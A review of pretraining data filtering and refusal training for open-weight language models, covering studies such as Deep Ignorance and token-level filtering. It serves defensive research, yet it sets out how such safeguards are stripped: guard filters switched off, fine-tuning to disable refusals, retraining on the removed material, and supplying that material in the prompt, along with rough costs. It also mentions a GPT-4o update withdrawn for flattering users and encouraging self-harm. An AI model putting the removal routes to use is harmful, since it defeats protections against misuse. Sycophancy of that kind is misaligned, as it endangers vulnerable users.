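# Safety fine-tuning and content filtering for open-weight language models

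## How open-weight models are trained, and where safeguards can be added

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large amount of text. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

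The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the world can study or adapt such models only if someone publishes the weights. People can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, which lets them keep sensitive data there. But publishing the weights takes away the developer's controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

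Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The lead has since shrunk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they allow the model to help develop software exploits when it works as an agent. Bengio and colleagues say there is still a gap in the evidence on whether any technical safeguard prevents misuse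 of open-weight models in the real world.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Someone who downloads only a model's weights cannot see what text the developer trained it on, or what the developer removed from that text first. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such release from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) are more recent examples, and they come with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from successive stages of training.

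Developers of open-weight models often disclose little about how they pretrained them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosing pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 open-source entries met 16.07. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because access to code and data helps determine a model's group and also earns it points. The figures on data processing matter more for safety. Only 14 of the 27 open-weight entries earned credit for explaining why the developer processed the data, and only six for describing the techniques used. Without those details, an outside researcher who finds that an open-weight model knows little about dangerous viruses often can't tell whether data filtering worked or the model was weak in biology generally.

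### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The developer gathers text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next step, called midtraining, used another 100 billion tokens of selected material with an emphasis on mathematics and code. The model was then trained on 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents.

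Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer teaches the model to answer by collecting example requests, each with the answer the model should give, and training on them with the same next-token rule. The next stage is preference training, where each request has two answers, one marked as better. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model's starting probabilities as the reference point. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Developers use these same methods to train refusals, by including harmful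 requests among the examples and marking a refusal as the right answer.

The Olmo team reported that training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining, including midtraining and training on long documents, took about 47 of those days, and SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about nine. A mistake in the fine-tuning data therefore takes days to fix, whereas one in the pretraining data may mean repeating the whole run, and Casper and colleagues warn that it may be discovered only at the end.

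The training stages are not sharply separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, so their "base" model had already been trained on assistant-style text before fine-tuning began.

### What the web data contains

Most pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classified a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned-up datasets, C4 and FineWeb. They separated toxic pages, which promote harm or give instructions for it, from topical pages, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report or a suicide-prevention page does.

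| Dataset | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

More than half of the toxic material in Common Crawl was sexual. FineWeb, whose makers had already filtered out pages by keyword, was almost as toxic as the raw archive, with less pornography but more material on self-harm and extreme dieting. These shares are estimates, because the labels came from prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o, which missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a hand-labelled test. The categories also omit dangerous technical text, which matters a good deal for open-weight models. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads between animals is neither hateful nor illegal, and no category would cover it. Here, "unfiltered" data means data from which nobody has removed dangerous text, including technical text like this.

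A base model continues harmful text as readily as any other text because the pretraining loss has no term for harm. The model learns to predict the next token in a racist forum post just as it does in a bread recipe. Since a post that opens with abuse usually continues that way, the model is likely to continue it with more abuse.

Mendu and colleagues tested this on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, using 10,376 openings cut from web pages. When the opening was toxic, the resulting text was labelled toxic about 76% of the time. This probably overstates how much toxicity the models added, because the labelling prompt judged the already toxic opening together with the continuation. About 10% of safe openings also led to toxic text, and that figure doesn't have the same problem. But the researchers cut each passage at the point most likely to draw out something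 harmful, so ordinary text would turn toxic less often.

### Where a safeguard can go

A developer can remove dangerous text before pretraining, train the model to refuse during fine-tuning, or put a separate filter around the finished model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers all three. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. It did not include the protections that surround its own hosted products, and noted that businesses using gpt-oss would need to add their own in some settings.

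The separate filter is usually a guard model, a classifier that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it labels unsafe. Users of a hosted service have no access to the filter, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out without any skill. Casper and colleagues think such filters are well worth releasing alongside the weights, but exclude them from their list of safeguards specific to open models because the filters are so easy to switch off.

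Refusal training is harder to escape because it is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. But anyone who downloads the model can change the weights. Data filtering removes selected material before training. If the model never learned that material, there is no block to remove, and an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

How useful these safeguards are depends on who is running the model. Ordinary users don't modify the model, and often use it inside someone else's application. Refusal training and a well-chosen filter work well for them, and the more common problem is likely to be over-refusal, when the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

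A business that fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose, such as drafting legal letters or writing up medical notes, still changes its weights, and this can unintentionally weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The business may not notice unless it tests for this.

Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but someone who wants harmful output can use a model whose safeguards another person has already removed. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and a person with no training in machine learning can download one. Hosting sites can take such copies down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, though not for determined ones. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat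 any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal difficult.

### Knowledge and propensity

Here, a model's knowledge is what it is able to state or do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when asked. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent shows a propensity, but the refusal isn't evidence of whether it knows how. Ordinary users encounter only the propensity, while an attacker wants the knowledge and can try to remove the refusal behavior to get it.

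Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model tends to behave, while filtering the pretraining data can limit what it knows. Researchers disagree about how well filtering works. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as showing that filters covering whole fields of science can build durable safeguards. In the 2025 Deep Ignorance study, for example, filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. They also cite a test in which the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective, and suspect that much depends on the details of the filter.

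Casper and colleagues see data filtering as less resistant to tampering when it targets propensities, such as toxicity and refusal, than when it removes technical knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered a model's training data and added rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal, which reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Casper and colleagues still count this among the work on propensities. A plausible reason for the difference is that abuse requires very little information. A model fluent in everyday English already has the necessary words and can learn to be abusive from a few examples, but it could not guess the many details of a laboratory protocol.

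### Why rare documents are hard to filter

Data filters and guard models both rely on a classifier. Its recall is the share of dangerous documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. The base rate is the share of dangerous documents in the whole collection.

The base rate of dangerous documents is easy to overlook. In an invented example, a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate filters a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 are dangerous.

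| Invented example | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 54,500 | 945,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,750 divided by 54,500, or about 9%. The developer throws away more than ten harmless documents for each dangerous one, with a classifier that sounds excellent. In general, for recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

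precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, harmless documents far outnumber dangerous ones, so the false-positive rate *f* affects precision much more than recall does. In the example, perfect recall would still leave precision at about 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 49%. On a test set in which half the documents were dangerous, the same classifier would have had a precision of 95%.

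Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier, HarmFormer, that reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages. They had discarded most of the safe pages to balance the classes, so precision on the raw web would probably be lower. Even on the balanced set, precision fell to 0.59 and recall to 0.44 for hate and violence.

The mistakes are also concentrated in certain kinds of text. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that only reported on something hateful or violent. A filter for dangerous biology can similarly be expected to remove some ordinary biology, so losing 5% of all documents may mean losing a far larger share of those on one subject. In the example, 250 dangerous documents get past the filter, and nobody yet knows how many are too many. Larger models learn more from each document, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether these models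 will therefore need stricter filtering.

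## Filtering dangerous technical knowledge out of the training documents

The most detailed public test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch on the same collection of text, but for some of the models they first removed documents on the biology of dangerous pathogens. They then measured what each model knew, and how much the filtered models learned when trained on the missing subject. Several companies had already mentioned filtering their data for safety, but none had published what they removed, how they chose the documents or what difference the removal made.

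### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

A public exam on building biological weapons would itself be dangerous, so the researchers used a proxy benchmark, WMDP-Bio, which tests harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. Its 1,273 expert-written multiple-choice questions cover virology, genetic engineering, the history of bioweapons and related subjects. One question is which part of the immune system partly protects mice against one strain of flu after they have had another. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

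The benchmark also comes with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers that contain this kind of proxy knowledge, and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast. The filter depends on these labelled examples, so a developer who wanted to filter another subject would first have to find or make a similar collection.

### The two-stage filter

The filter starts with a list of keywords. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, go through 15,231 of the proxy papers and extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the model discarded terms with little bearing on biological risk. The researchers then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in the proxy papers, which left 6,178 terms. Many are narrow, such as "filoviruses" and "Newcastle disease virus", but the list also includes "bioinformatics"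 and "microcephaly".

A program searches every document for these terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them go straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents did. Searching for words takes little computation and needs no graphics processors, so this stage can handle a very large collection.

Documents with two or more listed terms can then go to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier to estimate the probability that a text contains proxy knowledge. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) give a one-line example of each outcome. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus passes the keyword list. Advice to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens fails the list, but the classifier lets it through. A text with steps for creating a pathogen fails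 both checks.

The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, about a third of which counted as proxy knowledge. They had a language model rewrite many of the scientific papers as lectures, articles and exams, because the same facts also appear on the web in those forms. They also added web pages that the keyword list had flagged and Llama had labelled.

The classifier's threshold is very strict. It scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk's estimated probability of containing proxy knowledge is above 0.0105, about 1%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. The keyword list flagged 8.42%, so by the classifier's estimate, only about one in nine flagged documents was more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge.

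O'Brien and colleagues built two main versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document it flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way, but in midtraining, the last eleventh of the training text, it removes only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects, or 4.96% of the total. The researchers replaced these with other documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on about as much science.

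### How much harmless text the filter removed

The keyword list caught 98% of the test documents that contained proxy knowledge. It would probably catch a smaller share across the web as a whole, because most of the test documents were papers, or rewritten papers, from the collection that supplied the keywords.

The researchers did not measure precision on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but precision was probably low. The list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents. If even half of those were dangerous, dangerous documents would make up more than 4% of a general web collection, which seems very unlikely for a subject this specialised.

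Even the weak filter, which uses a classifier, removed harmless documents such as a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to protect compiled code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce these errors.

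### Training the models and paying for the filter

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. Only the training documents differed, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the filter. The filtered models were trained on a small part of their data twice to reach the same number of tokens.

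The researchers put an unusually large share of scientific text into midtraining so that the model trained on unfiltered data would score above 50% on WMDP-Bio. The filter's effect would be hard to measure if even that model lacked knowledge of biology. They did not train any of the models to chat or refuse, so a low score reflects missing knowledge rather than a refusal to answer.

The cost of the filter looks small when measured in arithmetic operations. For a model with *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the training took about

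8.32 × *P* × *D* operations.

Training a model with 6.86 billion parameters (*P*) on 550 billion tokens (*D*) takes a total of 3.14 × 10²² operations. This is more than the usual estimate of 6*PD*, mainly because intermediate results are recomputed to save memory. Building the two-stage filter and running it on both the pretraining and midtraining data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training total. About half of this was used to generate the rewritten papers. The weak filter used 0.61%, since its classifier read only midtraining documents. A developer has to build the filter only once, so the share could be lower for a larger model.

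Relative to training, the filter seems to take more computing when measured in machine time than in operations. Filtering took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours if the whole cluster was reserved throughout, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. Much of the difference between the two measures may come from the word lookups, which run on ordinary processors and are not included in the count of operations. One filtering run can serve several models. All the pretraining for the study ran under a computing contract worth $476,000.

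### Correcting the benchmark

WMDP-Bio is seriously flawed as a measure of knowledge because someone who always chooses the longest answer gets 46%. The correct options were apparently written in more detail than the wrong ones. By favoring longer answers, a filtered model could appear to know biology that was missing from its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how common such clues were by giving three larger models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 items correctly, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently at random. The researchers removed those items and called the remaining 868 the Robust set.

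They also made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Here the researchers take each possible answer in turn and calculate how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question. For an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the score is

(1 / length of *a*) × Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | question, earlier tokens of *a*),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning just because they contain fewer tokens. This is called a cloze test. It can't include questions whose options refer to one another, such as "both A and D", so the researchers dropped 197 of these and kept 1,076.

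The corrections lowered scores substantially. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 questions with obvious clues, 43% on the Robust set and 36% on the cloze test. Well-known open-weight models of a similar size showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72% on the full benchmark and 46% on the cloze test.

### What the filtered models knew

The last column of the table shows the average score on four general tests. They cover academic subjects (MMLU), everyday physics, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation for a story.

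| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Robust set | Cloze test | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the cloze test, both filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice Robust set, weak filtering removed only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above it. The remaining advantage may come partly from real knowledge and partly from subtler clues in the answer options, since the researchers removed only the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

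The filtered models might also have done worse because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the Robust set, so the gap between them barely changed.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on the test of predicting last words. Removing virology papers does not obviously explain this gain, so it would be unwise to credit it to filtering. These tests are too broad to show whether filtering damaged the model's knowledge of a small neighbouring field, such as vaccine research.

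All the models in the study were weak by current standards. Its unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, while four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%. Models that capable are trained on far more text and may be able to infer more from what the filter leaves in.

### How the filter held up under further training

Circuit breaking is a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtering did about as well as circuit breaking at first, but their results differed once the researchers trained the models further.

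In the main test, the researchers trained each model on two passes through the 24,453 proxy papers, which took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because the benchmark's questions came from the same body of papers. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and the longest comparable test they could find had run for 3,000 steps.

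The filtered models learned from the papers but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end of training. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to such training as the best earlier methods.

They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a business might train a model on its own harmless documents. This training did not change the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio, but it soon made circuit breaking ineffective. This may be the study's most useful result for businesses that adapt models in good faith.

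Some of the publicity overstated the evidence. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the model's scores rose during those attempts, and the study tested answers to harmless exam questions, not dangerous tasks. The researchers are more modest in EleutherAI's companion article, *Deep Ignorance*, where they write that they expect enough high-quality data to overcome the filter and hope it will hold against people who have little such data.

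### Whether data is the attacker's bottleneck

That hope rests on the argument that attackers may lack a good collection of text on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the computers, code and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. Collecting the text may be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the researchers infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless proxy.

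The $200,000 is only a rough guide, because it covered exam questions as well as papers, and subjects other than biology. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database, so the money was spent on choosing and labelling them. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it. As a precaution, they did not release the documents their filter removed.

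Computing power is clearly not the obstacle to reversing a data filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one of the study's training runs would cost about $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. After the $50 run, the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one, so a complete reversal might cost more than estimated, though it would still be cheap.

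Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words. They first trained the models without viral proteins, which made them worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. They then trained the models on the omitted sequences. Restoring the lost performance took no more than about $80 of processor time, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The sequences came from UniRef50, a public database, so an attacker would not have needed to build an expert collection. This supports the argument that data is the bottleneck, but it also means that filtering offers little lasting protection where the data is public and well organised.

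Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that, by another measure, much less further training was enough to undo filtering. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This was roughly 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting medical text, it needed 2.1 million tokens to match the unfiltered model, about twenty times as many.

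The two studies differ in model size and subject, but the choice of measure probably matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it knows enough to answer exam questions. A claim that a filter resists a given number of tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

A more basic objection comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance measured in the Deep Ignorance models partly reflects how their parameters are represented, not only what the filter kept them from learning. The evidence comes from short runs of 293 updates, repeated three times, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues also used the full benchmark, including the questions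 with obvious clues, and held back only 100 questions for testing. Their objection still matters for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a developer can't assume a model will be slow to learn the contents of certain documents just because they were left out of its training. Rosati and colleagues say that this limits what filtering can certify, but that filtering may still be useful.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

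A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 proxy papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models did little better than chance when given only the question, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract.

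Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one. But no defence in the study withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt, because the training disabled the circuit breaking and the abstract supplied the facts that the filter had removed.

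In the 2025 paper, the researchers argued against worrying too much about attackers giving a model the text it never saw in training. Anyone who can find that text could simply read it, so the model would add little. Lead author Kyle O'Brien has since changed his mind, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that he gave too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. By the same reasoning, an attacker who has the right papers but can't turn them into a working plan might get a great deal of help from a model that wasn't trained on those papers.

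A reader of O'Brien's original post about the study was concerned that a model with general knowledge of chemistry and biology might infer the missing facts, using the same reasoning that makes it useful for other work. The study's models were too small to test this. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem, asking whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that a filter has correctly approved. They also doubt that filtering builds durable safeguards for narrow scientific topics, and leave open whether it can separate attack from defence in computer security.

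The results for larger models are mixed so far. In the protein experiments, filtering had a bigger effect on larger models because the unfiltered ones improved faster with size. But those models predict sequences and do not reason through problems in words.

### Training on false documents

If removing true information from the training data makes a model harder to misuse, replacing it with false information might make it harder still. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having Claude rewrite the proxy papers in two ways and mixing the results into the midtraining data. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the technical content with a jumble of high-school cell biology.

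The false documents didn't work as intended. They slightly slowed the models' progress on multiple-choice questions during further training, but often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that exposure to so much biological language made the models better at spotting clues in the answer options. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. A more carefully made set of documents might do better, but would take considerably more work to produce.

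O'Brien now says he is "somewhat worried" that the study gave too optimistic a picture of filtering. He still considers it a success that filtering stops a model from initially learning a subject. But he thinks the paper should have put more emphasis on how an attacker could get around filtering, and he worries that companies are treating it as a complete solution. He thinks open-weight developers need a method that keeps a model from learning dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. He believes the science needed for such a method is still missing, and that more aggressive filtering will only work for a time.

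## Choosing how finely and how strictly to filter

In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents. A designer can also remove single tokens and keep the text around them. Either way, the designer has to decide how suspicious a document or token must look before the filter removes it, and find labelled examples to train the classifier.

### Whole documents or single tokens

Dangerous sentences can appear in otherwise harmless documents. A long history of farming might include one paragraph on anthrax as a weapon, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep that paragraph or remove the whole history. Keeping it is risky because models can learn from short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

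In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted models that knew little medicine but were still competent in biology, the closest field to it. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

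They filtered tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token as context for what follows, but training does not teach it to predict that token. The loss becomes

−Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁),

where *mₜ* is 0 if the classifier flagged token *xₜ*, and 1 otherwise. With token removal, Rathi and Radford also replaced each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never saw the word at all. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about medical words from seeing them in use. Removal prevents this, at the price of sentences with holes in them.

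One study compared token and document filtering at different levels of strictness by training 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. When both kinds of filter made models equally bad at predicting medical papers, the token filter did less damage to predictions of biology papers.

### Measuring the effect as a compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measure a filter's strength as a compute slowdown. This is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For example, if the filtered model trains for 700 hours and an unfiltered model matches it on medical text after 7 hours on the same machine, the slowdown is 100.

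For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. In the example, an unfiltered model would match the document-filtered model after about 23 hours and the token-filtered model after six minutes. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than it looks, because it seems to rely on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one in the series. Training compute for models of this kind grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest.

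The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities, though the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a weaker effect on these answers.

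An attacker starts from the finished model and doesn't have to repeat its training, so a compute slowdown doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by training their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At the largest model size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as much, and the token-removal model 13 times as much.

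Token removal is thus clearly harder to reverse, though by a factor far below 7,000. The result for document filtering is also much weaker than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported, but they measured recovery with exam questions rather than text prediction.

### Finding the labels

A token filter has to identify the dangerous words in a document, but nobody has large collections of text with such words labelled. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of text, and another model can describe it briefly. The researchers took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude describe its features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600.

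They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average. They then added any neighbouring token that activated even one medical feature, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. The second step lets the filter catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is obviously medical.

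Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire training collection would be too expensive, so they used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The smaller classifier uses two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the text on either side of a word like "virus" can show whether it refers to medicine or computing. A linear classifier then combines what the two models compute.

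Rathi and Radford judged classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Rathi and Radford's classifier, which pairs a forward model and a backward model with 224 million parameters each, scored 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for their filter, scored 0.812 when Rathi and Radford used it the same way. The largest gain, from 0.834 to 0.880, came from replacing a single small model, trained to fill in missing words, with the forward and backward pair. Training the pair on extra medical text barely changed this score.

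Developers without a suitable autoencoder can use coarser labels. Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. A token classifier trained on these labels produced a filter only slightly worse than the original. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels also became more accurate than that classifier, but document classifiers did not.

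Mistakes in the labels are still expensive. To measure their cost, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of the classifier's decisions before filtering. If a classifier has accuracy *a* and someone reverses a share *r* of its decisions, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

Their best classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so reversing 10% of its decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this sharply reduced the compute slowdown, and further errors had less effect. Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. One that regularly misses the same kind of document could leave a whole topic in the training data, and random reversals can't measure how much harm that does.

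### Setting the threshold

A designer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes anything even slightly suspicious. This removes nearly all the medical text, but also a good deal of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work for larger models, because they learn enough about the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But stricter filters made the models worse in all areas, and the developer needs plenty of spare data and computing power.

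In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) experimented with different thresholds for filtering text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six methods of classifying documents, from a list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy in its prompt. They had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they asked Claude to write some. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, the benchmark whose biology section O'Brien and colleagues used, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary science questions.

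Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score on the synthetic test documents, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on all the training data. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and could process all of it. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second step after the small model, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions, a score the filter was meant to lower. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents for the F1 scores to carry over. A developer who chooses a classifier by its score on synthetic text could easily choose the wrong one.

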